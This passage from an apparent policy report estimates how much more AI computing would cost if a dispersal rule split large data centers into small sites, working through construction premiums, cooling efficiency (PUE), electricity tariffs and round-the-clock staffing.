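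Both sets also mix the size of the site with the size of the owner. Rogers mentions discounts on large orders as one reason big sites are cheaper. However, Google's Paul Henry told Data Center Dynamics that the makers of generators and backup batteries were already selling to the biggest builders at very thin margins. A company's size can't reduce their prices much further, so the discount probably explains only part of the 26%.

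In Rogers's model, occupancy, the share of a data center's capacity that its owner actually uses, affects cost more than size does. He compares a company's own data center with rented space in a large, full one by multiplying the size ratio by 0.9 and dividing by occupancy. A site of 1–5 megawatts then costs 26% more than rented space if it is 90% full, and 89% more if it is 60% full. Small sites often fill slowly because companies build them for future demand. A permitted user who moved existing chips into new sites could fill them on the first day and avoid most of the cost of unused capacity.

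### Large campuses made of repeated buildings

A campus may be a poor example of economies of scale if it is really a group of medium-sized data centers on the same site. McKinsey reports that most developers build several copies of a data center on one site, each with its own backup systems. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google's European campuses followed this pattern, with buildings of 32–60 megawatts. By 2021 Google had a standard 88-megawatt building, with four or five on a full campus.

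Putting each building of such a campus on its own site would leave most of the machinery unchanged. Suppose a gigawatt campus has 20 buildings of 50 megawatts, each with 13 working generators and a spare. It would need 280 generators whether the buildings were together or on 20 separate sites. Hamilton's judgment that AWS would gain little from building larger than about 32 megawatts is consistent with this.

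The owner would still lose the savings from sharing things like roads, a substation and a fiber connection. Turner & Townsend finds that very large AI training campuses, with several connected buildings working together, have economies of scale that single data centers are less likely to achieve, but it does not quantify them. Developers could also design future campuses to share more. McKinsey criticizes the repeated design for this reason and suggests planning backup equipment for the whole campus instead of building by building. It estimates that better design and construction could save 10–20% of capital spending per data center. That estimate also covers standard designs and closer cooperation with contractors, which would work just as well across many sites, so a dispersal rule would prevent only part of the saving.

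Size also adds some costs. A large site may need its own substation, while a small one can connect to lines that already serve the area. Jones warned that a project's complexity grows faster than its megawatts and that mistakes become much more expensive. McKinsey adds that a large site needs thousands of workers at the peak of construction, in an industry already short of electricians and other skilled workers. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (2025), a study of costs from construction to operation, notes that a data center costs more to build if more of its servers can draw on the same pool of power, though the owner can then use that power more fully.

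Splitting a campus of repeated buildings avoids a construction cost penalty only if the cap is large enough to leave each building whole. A cap of 100 megawatts would leave even Google's 88-megawatt design intact, but a cap of 20 megawatts would split it into five. Standard buildings may also have grown since 2021 as AI companies moved to larger campuses, in which case the penalty would begin at a higher cap.

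### Factory-built sites

Modular construction moves work from the site to a factory, which assembles blocks of electrical or cooling equipment, or complete small data centers. Trucks then deliver them to a prepared foundation. This could help small sites in particular, because a factory that makes 1,000 identical 1-megawatt modules can spread its design and tooling costs over all of them, even if each goes to a different site.

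Large builders already use prefabrication. Prefabricated parts make up 40–60% of an average data center, and 80–85% in some leading companies' designs, according to McKinsey. Google planned to move about half of its construction hours into factories. With standard designs and detailed planning, it had cut construction time from 22 months to less than 18 and was aiming for 12. A small modular site would therefore compete with large sites that are also built mostly from factory-made parts.

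One designer's prices suggest that small sites can nonetheless be cheaper. In a webinar that Data Center Dynamics ran with the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, Peter Sacco said a traditional design costs $10–12 million per megawatt for a hyperscaler and $8–9 million for an ordinary company or a small local site. He argued that modular construction and less supporting equipment could cut the cost to $6.5 million, or to $4.5 million for a Tier II data center, which has some spare equipment but only one path for delivering power.

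Sacco's traditional prices are about a fifth to a quarter lower for the small data center than for the large one, but they probably describe different kinds of building. A hyperscaler's design may include denser racks and more backup, and the $4.5 million price depends on accepting less protection against outages. Specification can change the price a great deal. People in the industry told Pilz and Heim of cryptocurrency mines, which need little security or backup, that cost as little as $500,000 per megawatt. A large site built to the same standard would also be cheap.

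AI chips also limit how basic a small site can be. Racks as dense as the GB200 system in Epoch AI's model need liquid cooling at a site of any size, with its 7–10% surcharge. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) puts the most demanding high-density projects at $14–16 million per megawatt. Factory construction probably narrows the cost gap between small and large sites, but each module still needs a foundation, a permit and a fiber connection, and the available prices don't show that small sites become cheaper per megawatt.

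### Converting a construction premium into a yearly cost

A reasonable figure for an AI data center is $12 million per megawatt, based on Turner & Townsend's prices for American cities plus the extra cost of liquid cooling. A 20% premium adds $2.4 million per megawatt. With a capital recovery factor of 0.13 for buildings, that is $0.31 million a year, or 3.7% of the $8.5 million baseline.

The premium at each site size depends mainly on whether cost per megawatt stops falling at the size of one standard building or keeps falling up to a gigawatt. The table shows both cases, using the exponent of 0.92 from Rogers's figures. The first case assumes that cost per megawatt is constant above 45 megawatts, as the repeated-building evidence suggests. The second applies the exponent up to a gigawatt.

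| Site size | Construction premium if savings stop at 45 MW | Added yearly cost, as a share of the baseline | Construction premium if savings continue to 1 GW | Added yearly cost, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 0% | 0% | 20% | 3.7% |
| 20 megawatts | 7% | 1.2% | 37% | 6.7% |
| 5 megawatts | 19% | 3.5% | 53% | 9.7% |
| 1 megawatt | 36% | 6.5% | 74% | 13.5% |

The first case is more plausible for companies that would otherwise build campuses of separate data centers. Its estimate could be too low if new AI campuses share much more equipment between buildings, and too high if most of Rogers's 26% reflects the owner's size. The 1-megawatt row is the least certain because it lies at the edge of Rogers's data, in the range where JLL's rents rise faster.

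Both cases assume that equipment prices would stay the same even if many owners split their sites at once, but suppliers are already struggling to meet demand. CRE Daily reports waits of 60–100 weeks for generators and 68–113 weeks for a common type of transformer, and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, cost 60% more in early 2026 than in December 2021. Splitting a gigawatt into 1-megawatt sites with two full-size generators each would require 2,000 generators with a total capacity of 2 gigawatts, while the campus of 50-megawatt buildings needs only a little over 1 gigawatt of generators. A low cap that took effect quickly could therefore raise prices for both small and large builders.

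## Electricity: how much a small site uses and what it pays

Electricity accounts for only 7% of the yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt site, but small sites usually pay more for it per megawatt. They tend to use more power for cooling and lose more in their electrical equipment, and they often pay a higher price per kilowatt-hour.

Computing equipment needs the same power wherever it is installed. At the 71% utilization in Epoch AI's model, a megawatt of it uses about 6,220 megawatt-hours a year. PUE, the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, determines how much more the site has to buy. Each extra 0.1 of PUE adds 622 megawatt-hours a year per megawatt of equipment. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $52,000, or 0.6% of the baseline cost.

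### Why small sites waste more power

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. As a rule of thumb, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* attributes 60–80% of a data center's overhead to cooling, 15–30% to electrical losses, and 5–20% to lighting and other uses. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, use the most electricity within cooling, followed by fans and pumps. Electrical losses occur mainly in transformers and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed equipment that supplies power after a grid failure until the generators start.

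Electricity use for cooling varies most from site to site. Cooling takes about 7% of all the electricity at an efficient hyperscale data center and more than 30% at a less efficient company-owned one, according to *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a report by eu-LISA, the European Union (EU) agency that runs border and security databases. The efficient sites save mostly through free cooling, which means running their chillers less and using outside air or water from cooling towers when the weather is cool enough. Many small sites have a simpler system that circulates refrigerant through coils in the computer room. It is cheap to install, but its compressor has to run whenever there is heat to remove, unless the owner adds equipment for free cooling.

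Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) gives the assumptions behind the official American estimates. Its smallest category is closets and server rooms that average less than 150 square feet. The laboratory's model assumes that these rooms stay within a narrow range of temperature and humidity, while hyperscale sites allow a wider range and can therefore use free cooling for more of the year. It also assumes that the uninterruptible power supply delivers 77–85% of the power it receives in the smallest rooms and 90–99% at hyperscale and AI sites.

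Differences in UPS efficiency alone account for a good part of the difference in PUE. A UPS that is 81% efficient, the middle of the lower range, draws 1.23 kilowatt-hours for each one it delivers. At 94.5%, the middle of the upper range, it draws 1.06. The difference adds about 0.18 to PUE, which costs $93,000 per megawatt per year. The wasted power also becomes heat that the cooling system has to remove.

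Partly empty sites also waste a larger share of their electricity, because some of the overhead is the same at any load. Suppose a 1-megawatt site needs 100 kilowatts for equipment that runs all the time, plus 0.15 kilowatts for each kilowatt of computing. Its PUE is 1.25 at full load and 1.40 at 40% load. Spare equipment also raises overhead. If two UPS units share a load that either could carry alone, each runs at half its capacity or less, where it is usually less efficient. For the same reason, eu-LISA expects a data center with the highest level of backup to use more energy than a similar one with slightly less backup.

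Some of the large sites' advantage comes from water. Cooling systems that evaporate water generally need less electricity than dry ones. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* reports that larger European sites tend to use more water per unit of computing power. A small site could also use evaporative cooling, but its owner would need to treat the water and maintain a cooling tower for a much smaller load.

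### PUE at sites of different sizes

The most detailed official figures come from the EU, which requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) analyzed the first round of reports. The table shows the average PUE it found in each size band and what the difference from Epoch AI's figure of 1.14 would cost at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71% utilization.

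| Site size | Sites reporting | Average PUE | Extra yearly cost per megawatt | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kilowatts | 101 | 1.63 | $254,000 | 3.0% |
| 500 kilowatts–1 megawatt | 140 | 1.64 | $259,000 | 3.1% |
| 1–2 megawatts | 185 | 1.55 | $213,000 | 2.5% |
| 2–10 megawatts | 215 | 1.47 | $171,000 | 2.0% |
| Over 10 megawatts | 50 | 1.21 | $36,000 | 0.4% |

The smallest band probably looks better than it should. Most EU countries do not require sites below 500 kilowatts to report, so those that do may be more efficient than most, though Germany requires reports from 300 kilowatts and German sites make up almost half the sample. The Commission also suggests that the smallest sites may have less backup equipment, which would lower their PUE.

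The data have other weaknesses. The Green Web Foundation estimates that about 36% of the data centers that should have reported did so, and the Commission judged 14% of the PUE figures potentially unreliable. In *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), the Uptime Institute found that doubts about quality remained after the second round of reports. Some averages in the country breakdown are also based on very few sites. The average of 2.56 for Finnish sites of 500 kilowatts to 1 megawatt comes from only two data centers.

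The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, nonetheless concluded from the first round of reporting that Europe's small data centers were less wasteful than large providers had claimed. Those providers had argued for moving computing into their own buildings by saying that small sites had PUEs well above 2 or even 3. The reported gap of about 0.4 is much smaller than those figures suggest. However, owners of very inefficient sites had good reason not to report, so the true gap could be wider. Even a PUE of 2 would cost only about $446,000 more per megawatt than the baseline, or 5.2%.

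The Uptime Institute's worldwide annual survey shows the same pattern. In *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, Dietrich and Donnellan (2025) analyzed 519 data centers. Of those below 1 megawatt, 37% had a PUE under 1.5, compared with 67% of those above 20 megawatts, so the two groups overlap a lot.

The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports that the average PUE in the 2026 survey was 1.52 when every site counted equally and 1.36 when sites were weighted by capacity. Three years earlier, the figures were 1.58 and 1.47, according to Davis's *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms* (2024). The difference grew from 0.11 to 0.16 because large sites improved faster. The gap between small and large sites is larger than this difference, since both averages include sites of every size.

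*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US facilities serving AI equipment had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all US data centers. A difference of 0.3 in PUE costs about $156,000 per megawatt per year, or 1.8% of the baseline. But the report's model assigns every server with AI chips to a hyperscale site or a large site with several tenants, and many of those servers have liquid cooling. The lower estimate therefore describes large, modern AI facilities, and a small AI site could fall anywhere between the two.

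### Separating size from age, climate and skill

A dispersal rule would lead owners to build new small sites, but most of the small sites in these surveys are old. In Dietrich and Donnellan's sample, about two-thirds of the North American and European data centers ten years old or less had a PUE below 1.5. The share fell to about half for those aged 11 to 20 years, and worldwide it was a third for those older than 20. The difference between new and old sites is about as large as the difference between the largest and smallest.

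The effects of size and age on PUE are hard to separate because big sites are usually newer. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found an average PUE of 1.45 for the largest data center that each respondent's company runs, and they attribute part of these sites' advantage to their being newer. Recent designs routinely reach 1.3 or better where the climate allows free cooling. Owners of small old sites have less reason to upgrade, because an upgrade that pays for itself at 20 megawatts may save too little at 500 kilowatts. Nobody seems to have published PUE by size for new sites only, which would separate the two effects.

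Climate affects how much cooling a site needs, even within one country. eu-LISA calculates that Strasbourg, which is cooler than Toulouse, has 43% more potential for free cooling and needs 33% less mechanical cooling. A company building one large site can choose a cool place for it, but a rule setting minimum distances between sites might push some small ones into warmer places. A low PUE is still possible in a hot climate, as a few sites in the Middle East and Africa run below 1.3.

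The operator's skill and effort also affect PUE. Equinix, which rents out data center space around the world, lowered its average PUE from 1.54 in 2019 to 1.39 in 2024, according to its *Is PUE Dead?* (2025). That average includes new buildings, so better management can't explain all of the improvement. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives an average of 1.09 for the company's large data centers in 2024, which is lower than the figure in Epoch AI's model.

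Google's low figure may be partly due to its control of both the computers and the buildings. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an analysis funded by Amazon Web Services, compared figures that the largest operators publish. Companies that design their servers and buildings together tended to have a lower PUE, because they can choose servers that tolerate warmer air and build a cooling system to match. A landlord has to cool whatever servers its tenants bring. Because this advantage comes from how the company designs its equipment and buildings, the company would keep it after splitting its computing into small data centers.

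### How efficient a new liquid-cooled site could be

The liquid cooling that dense AI racks need would remove one of the main disadvantages of a small site. Water carries heat away from a chip much better than air does, so it can be fairly warm and still cool the chip. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumes that liquid-cooled AI equipment uses a type of system that can take water at up to 45°C. Outdoor air is almost always cooler than that, so a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator with fans, can remove most of the heat without a chiller.

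Dry coolers and pumps come in small sizes, so this method doesn't depend on a large building. EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, tested cooling that brings liquid directly to the chip specifically as an option for small data centers in its *Evaluation of Liquid Cooling Technologies*. A new site would also have a modern UPS, which wastes much less power than the old units in many server rooms.

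Some disadvantages would remain. Part of the heat still goes into the room's air, so a small site needs a conventional cooling system to remove it. Small pumps and fans are usually somewhat less efficient than big ones. Spare units make up a larger share of the equipment, and nobody is on site all day to notice when two air conditioners work against each other, which the laboratory calls a common fault. Data centers also tend to miss their efficiency targets, and according to eu-LISA, one designed for a PUE of 1.3 often reaches only 1.4 in operation.

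Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act set a maximum PUE of 1.2 for data centers that open from July 2026. Davis expected that even owners of new buildings might struggle to meet this limit if they also wanted a high level of backup. Owners who accepted less backup would have a better chance of meeting it.

A PUE of about 1.3 seems a reasonable guess for a new liquid-cooled site of 1 megawatt. That is 0.16 above the baseline, and the extra power costs $83,000 a year, or 1.0%. At the average European site of similar size, the extra power costs two to three times as much. A PUE of 1.25 is plausible at 5 megawatts, and 1.2 at 20 megawatts. A site of 100 megawatts should match the baseline, because it is as large as the standard buildings that make up many campuses.

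An owner who converted small sites from air to liquid cooling could save more electricity than a comparison of PUE would show. A server's own fans count as part of the IT load, as SemiAnalysis explains, and liquid cooling removes most of them. Suppose air-cooled servers use 100 kilowatts, including 10 for fans, and the building adds 20. The total is 120 kilowatts and the PUE is 1.20. If liquid cooling cuts the fan power to 2 kilowatts and the building still adds 20, the total falls to 112 kilowatts, but the PUE rises to 1.22.

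Liquid cooling helps less at a 20-kilowatt site, which can power two eight-chip servers. These servers use air cooling, and their owner would probably put them in an existing room with an ordinary air conditioner. A PUE of 1.6, close to the European average for the smallest sites, is a fair assumption. That PUE would add about 2.8% to the yearly cost at the baseline electricity price, but a site this small would rarely get that price.

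### What small customers pay per kilowatt-hour

American commercial customers, such as shops and offices, paid an average of about 12.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and industrial customers about 8.1 cents, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Epoch AI's 8.34 cents is an industrial price. Paying the commercial average instead would add $316,000 to the yearly bill for a megawatt of computing at a PUE of 1.14. That is 3.7% of the baseline, about twice the effect of adding 0.3 to the PUE.

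A 1-megawatt data center is large for a commercial or industrial customer, however. With a PUE of 1.3, it uses about 8,100 megawatt-hours a year, compared with roughly 75 for the average American commercial customer and a little over 1,000 for the average industrial one. It should usually qualify for a lower price than a shop does, whichever category its utility puts it in.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and the British government both publish business electricity prices in the same seven bands of yearly consumption. Prices generally fall from one band to the next. A 20-kilowatt site uses about 200 megawatt-hours a year, which puts it in the second-lowest band (20 to 500 megawatt-hours). A 1-megawatt site falls in the fourth band (2,000 to 20,000) and a 5-megawatt site in the fifth. The top band starts at 150,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-megawatt site would come close to that threshold,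 and a 100-megawatt site would use more than four times as much. Sites above 20 megawatts mostly share the top band, so these statistics show little about price differences between them, though a very large customer may still negotiate a better contract.

Part of the price difference comes from the cost of delivery. Power travels long distances at high voltage, and local networks then reduce the voltage in steps. A very large site connects to the high-voltage lines and owns its substation, so it doesn't pay for the local network or for the energy lost there. A 1-megawatt site uses the local network and pays its share of the cost. Because this part of the price depends on the size of each site, an owner with a thousand small sites would pay it at every one.

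The price per kilowatt-hour also depends on how steady the demand is. Utilities charge many businesses for their highest demand in the month as well as for the energy they use, because the network has to be big enough for the peak. The load factor is average demand divided by peak demand. Suppose the charge is $15 per kilowatt of monthly peak. An office with a load factor of 30% uses 219 kilowatt-hours a month for each kilowatt of peak, so the charge adds 6.8 cents to each kilowatt-hour. A data center with a load factor of 80% uses 584 kilowatt-hours, so the charge adds 2.6 cents. On the same tariff, a small data center with steady work would pay about 4 cents less per kilowatt-hour than the office.

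Not every AI site has steady work. Smith and colleagues report that servers running finished models for the public may be much less busy than the laboratory once assumed, because owners need enough of them for the busiest hours. They now expect such servers to average about 20% of their maximum computing over a year by 2030, and to draw 20% of their rated power when idle. If a busy server draws 70% of its rated power, the average draw is 30% and the load factor is about 43%. The peak charge in the example would then be 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

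At that level of activity, a site would also use far less electricity in total. A megawatt of servers drawing 30% of its rated power uses about 2,600 megawatt-hours a year instead of 6,220, so an extra 0.3 of PUE costs about $66,000, less than 1% of the baseline. For permitted users whose servers are often idle, the figures based on 71% utilization are therefore closer to an upper estimate.

### What an owner can still buy centrally

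A company with many small sites can combine part of its electricity purchases, usually through a power purchase agreement. This is a long-term contract with a particular wind farm, solar farm or other power plant. The buyer gets a predictable price, often below the grid price, and the seller can use the promised steady income to finance construction. The Green Web Foundation notes that only the largest companies, with their own purchasing teams, tend to use these contracts. A company that split up a very large site would still be large enough to use them.

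Some of these contracts are purely financial, so the power doesn't have to reach any particular site. Suppose the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour. When the market price is $70, the power plant pays the company $20 per megawatt-hour, and when it is $40, the company pays the plant $10. Each data center buys its electricity from its local supplier. The contract protects the company against changes in the market price, as long as prices near its sites rise and fall roughly with the price near the plant.

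The owner can't buy electricity delivery centrally for all the sites, because each one pays local network charges and any local electricity taxes based on its own size and location. In many American states, each site must also buy the energy itself from the local utility at a published price. Virginia makes an exception for customers above 5 megawatts, but the smallest sites wouldn't qualify.

The benefit of central buying therefore depends on each site's electricity market. Where customers can choose a supplier, an owner of small sites may lose little more than the difference in delivery charges. In a state with a local monopoly, the owner pays the tariff for a customer of each site's size, and only a financial contract offers some protection against price changes.

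### Connection charges and tariffs for very large loads

A site's owner usually pays upfront for some of the equipment that connects it to the grid. The cost per megawatt doesn't fall steadily as sites grow, because larger connections need different equipment. An ordinary American distribution line carries on the order of 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site can often connect to an existing line with a short extension and a transformer. A 5-megawatt site might take half the line's capacity, so the utility may have to strengthen the line. At 20 megawatts, a site usually needs its own lines or a new substation, and at 100 megawatts it normally needs a connection to the high-voltage network.

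If a connection cost a 1-megawatt site $300,000, the yearly charge at Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 would be $39,000, or about 0.5% of the baseline. The gigawatt site pays for a substation too, so only the difference between the two sites' connection costs would count as a penalty. That difference could be negative where a suitable line runs past the small site's building.

Since 2025, new rules for very large customers have given small sites another advantage. A utility may have to build power plants and lines to serve a data center that needs hundreds of megawatts. If the data center closes early or never uses all the power it requested, other customers will pay for that construction. Regulators and state legislatures have responded with special terms for customers above a certain size.

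| State | Which customers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon (2025 law) | Data centers above 20 megawatts | A separate customer class and contracts of at least 10 years |
| Ohio (AEP Ohio, 2025) | New data centers above 25 megawatts | Payment for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years |
| Virginia (Dominion, from January 2027) | Customers of 25 megawatts or more | 14-year contracts, with payment for at least 85% of the agreed delivery capacity and 60% of the generation capacity |
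| Indiana (Indiana Michigan Power, 2025) | 70 megawatts at one site, or 150 megawatts in total | Contracts of at least 12 years, with payment for at least 80% of the agreed capacity |
| Texas (2025 law) | New customers of 75 megawatts or more | A fee of at least $100,000 for the first grid study, and possible cuts in supply during emergencies |

Sites of 1 or 5 megawatts fall below all the single-site thresholds. A 20-megawatt site is borderline because the thresholds apply to its total draw, not just its IT load. With a PUE of 1.2 at full load, it draws 24 megawatts, which is above Oregon's limit but just below Ohio's and Virginia's. With a PUE of 1.3, it would draw 26 megawatts and exceed all three, so a slightly less efficient cooling system could bind its owner to a contract of ten years or more.

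These terms barely change the bill of a site that uses the power it requested. The Texas study fee is also trivial, at about $1,300 per megawatt for a 75-megawatt customer. The cost falls on owners whose plans go wrong. For example, a site in Ohio that requested 100 megawatts but peaks at 60 has to pay for 85, which makes those charges 42% higher per megawatt used. A small site avoids that risk, and its owner can add sites one at a time as demand grows.

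Small sites might lose this advantage under a dispersal rule. If every large company split its data centers, utilities would face much the same total demand and the same risk of building too much. Regulators could then lower the thresholds or count all of an owner's sites together. Indiana already does the latter for some companies, applying a limit of 150 megawatts to their total demand across several sites served by the same utility.

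### The energy penalty at each site size

The table combines the PUE estimates with assumed prices. It uses Epoch AI's 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour for sites of 20 megawatts or more, and the average American commercial price for a 20-kilowatt site. The prices for 1-megawatt and 5-megawatt sites are guesses between those two. The table excludes connection charges and the risk of minimum payments.

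| Site size | PUE | Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly energy cost per megawatt | Increase, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 1.14 | 8.34 cents | $591,000 | 0% |
| 20 megawatts | 1.20 | 8.34 cents | $622,000 | 0.4% |
| 5 megawatts | 1.25 | 9.5 cents | $739,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 megawatt | 1.30 | 10.5 cents | $849,000 | 3.0% |
| 20 kilowatts | 1.60 | 12.8 cents | $1,274,000 | 8.0% |

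At 1 megawatt, about a third of the increase comes from the higher PUE and the rest from the price, which is less certain. The energy penalty for a 1-megawatt site would be 5.2% if it paid the full commercial average and 1.0% if it paid the industrial price. Location can matter more than either PUE or price differences due to size, since industrial prices differ between American states by more than the 2 cents that separate the 1-megawatt and 100-megawatt rows. For a 20-kilowatt site, the 8% increase is less than $14,000 a year.

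## Staff, security and maintenance

Staffing costs little at a gigawatt site, where labor, maintenance, land, tax and water together make up about 4% of the total yearly cost. But as sites shrink, staffing cost per megawatt rises faster than any other cost, because some jobs need a person on site at all hours, however few chips the site holds.

### The cost of one post filled around the clock

Keeping one post filled at all times takes nearly five full-time employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works about 1,800 of them after vacation, sickness and training. An industry expert interviewed for KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) put the number at four, but four people would each have to average 42 hours a week with no time off.

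At an illustrative $120,000 per person, including benefits and payroll taxes, one technician post costs $584,000 a year. Guards usually cost less, and at $70,000 per guard, one guard post costs $341,000 a year. The table shows these costs as a share of a site's total yearly cost at the baseline rate.

| Site size | One technician | One technician and one guard | Two technicians and one guard |
|---|---|---|---|
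| 100 megawatts | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 megawatts | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 megawatts | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 1 megawatt | 6.9% | 10.9% | 17.7% |
| 20 kilowatts | 340% | 540% | 890% |

The last column shows a realistic crew for a site that has to be very reliable. In *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, Van Loo (2015) gives the Uptime Institute's advice that data centers that must keep running during maintenance should have at least one or two qualified operators on site at all times. He adds that inspection rounds and alarms rarely fill a whole shift, so the same people can do other maintenance. A larger site needs more posts only when that work takes more hours than the existing staff have.

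### Staffing at real data centers

Virginia has the largest data center market in the world. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimates that the state's data centers had over 8,000 full-time workers, including contractors such as guards and electricians. The data centers occupied some 340 buildings and drew about 5,050 megawatts, so the average building had about 24 workers and drew about 15 megawatts. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* lists the permanent jobs that developers expect to create at the largest campuses.

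| Site | Power | Workers | Workers per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Wisconsin | 1 gigawatt | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 1 gigawatt | 100–1,000 | 0.1–1.0 |
| Google, Kansas City | 500 megawatts | 200 | 0.4 |
| Average Virginia building | 15 megawatts | 24 | 1.6 |

The Virginia ratio could be too low. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers. At the state's average density, such a building draws 20 megawatts, which gives 2.5 workers per megawatt. Over a quarter of the state's data center space dated from 2022 and 2023, and some of it may not have been fully staffed yet.

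KPMG puts engineering labor at a 30-megawatt site at $1.17–1.4 million a year, close to the $1.17 million that two technician posts would cost. All labor, including customer service, network monitoring and overheads, averages about $4 million at an American site of that size, or 1.6% of the baseline cost per megawatt.

These ratios suggest how large a site must be to keep a minimum crew busy. One technician post and one guard post take about ten people. A site has enough work for ten people at 6 megawatts by Virginia's ratio, and at 25 megawatts by Kansas City's. Smaller sites have to pay for staff hours they can't fill with useful work. One of KPMG's interviewees said that the same people can run anything from 30 to 80 megawatts, which suggests that large sites have room to grow before they need more staff.

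Part of the gap between Virginia and Kansas City comes from the type of business. Landlords that rent space to many customers employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscalers, according to Revelio Labs' *Not all data centers are created equal*, partly because they need sales and support staff. A hyperscaler that split its own campus wouldn't need those sales and support staff.

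A small staff can also cost an owner a tax break. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, but JLARC reports that a data center normally has to create at least 50 well-paid jobs and invest $150 million to qualify. At the state's average ratio, a 20-megawatt site would have only 32 workers. A 6% tax on $24 million of servers and network equipment per megawatt would add about $346,000 a year, or 4% of the baseline. Owners would avoid the tax if the state counted their sites together or lowered the threshold. It has already lowered the threshold to ten jobs in economically distressed areas.

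### Guards and maintenance visits

KPMG reports that security at a 30-megawatt site costs between $0.6 million and $1.3 million a year in most of the countries it covers, enough for about two to four guard posts. Savings per megawatt come mainly on campuses, where several buildings share a gatehouse, patrols and a control room. A single bigger building may not be cheaper to guard per megawatt, since it may have more entrances and a longer fence.

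Splitting a campus of 50-megawatt buildings would mean paying for more guards, but one extra post per building adds less than 0.1% to the yearly cost, whereas a guard post at a 1-megawatt site adds 4%. At the smaller site, the guards would be worth their cost only if they prevented yearly losses of at least 1.4% of the value of the servers and network equipment. Many owners would instead choose cameras, alarms and a security company that responds to them, unless the agreement required guards. The agreement might also require international inspectors, whose cost this estimate excludes.

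Maintenance covers the cooling and electrical machinery. KPMG puts it at about $2 million a year for a 30-megawatt American site, or 0.8% of the baseline per megawatt. The cost depends mostly on the number and complexity of the machines, and small sites have more machines per megawatt. Splitting a gigawatt campus into 1-megawatt sites would raise the number of generators from 280 to 2,000. Each small generator should be cheaper to service, but a specialist still has to travel to it. If maintenance cost twice as much per megawatt at a 1-megawatt site, the yearly total would rise by 0.8%.

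### The shortage of qualified staff

Staffing one technician post at each of 1,000 sites would take about 4,900 people. At Kansas City's ratio, a gigawatt campus needs about 400 workers of all kinds.

Operators already have trouble hiring. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and a third were losing staff to other employers. Skills gaps were most common in electrical work and in junior and mid-level operations, the roles a small site needs most. The Uptime Institute's *2025 Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey* found that 55% of operators said their salary spending had risen over the past year.

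A low cap on site size would push wages up further. If technicians' pay rose by 20%, staffing one post would cost a 1-megawatt site an extra 1.4% of its yearly budget, but a 20-megawatt site less than 0.1%.

Owners might also fill posts with people who can't do the job. Van Loo describes a data center that had two or three people on every shift, but only two of its entire staff were qualified to operate the critical equipment. When the others found a problem, they had to call someone in. The owner of such a site pays for round-the-clock staff but still gets slow repairs.

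### Work that an owner can do from anywhere

Administrators can do much of the work of running servers over a network, including installing updates, managing accounts, looking for errors and moving jobs away from faulty machines. The old ratios that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported, one administrator for about 140 servers or for more than 1,000, are for this software work, which an owner can do centrally for all its sites.

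Even taken at face value, the difference between those ratios would cost less than employing one technician. A 1-megawatt site of H100s has 100 eight-chip servers. It would need 0.7 of an administrator at the worse ratio and 0.1 at the better one, a difference of about $74,000 a year, or 0.9% of the baseline. An owner that administered its servers centrally would avoid this cost, so it doesn't belong in the dispersal penalty.

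Physical work is harder to centralize. In *The people challenge*, Ascierto, Brown and colleagues (2021) forecast the industry's staffing needs from a list of more than 230 job roles. They treated strategy and business support as corporate roles that depend on how many data centers a company has. But they assumed that every data center, whatever its size, needs someone to do the work of an electrician and a hardware technician. One person can fill several roles at a small site.

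### Sites without permanent staff

Ascierto and colleagues assumed that data centers of 5,000 square feet or less mostly rely on remote support and have no round-the-clock staff on site. A 5,000-square-foot site draws about 0.4 megawatts at Virginia's average power density, though dense AI racks could draw several megawatts in the same space.

Larger unstaffed sites are still unusual. Data Center Knowledge's *What Is an Unmanned Data Center, and Should You Use One?* reports that the vast majority of data centers depended on people on site in 2024, and that most of the exceptions were small sites that were hard for technicians to reach. Some owners leave a site unattended only at night or on weekends, according to TechTarget. One technician working a normal week would cost about $139,000 a year, including cover for absences, or 1.6% of the budget for a 1-megawatt site. Filling the post at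 all hours would take 6.9%.

Automation is making unstaffed sites more practical. The Uptime Institute's *AI and cooling* (2025) describes AI control of cooling as a step toward them, but says many operators still don't trust it. Software can adjust a pump or shut down an overheating rack, but someone has to replace broken parts.

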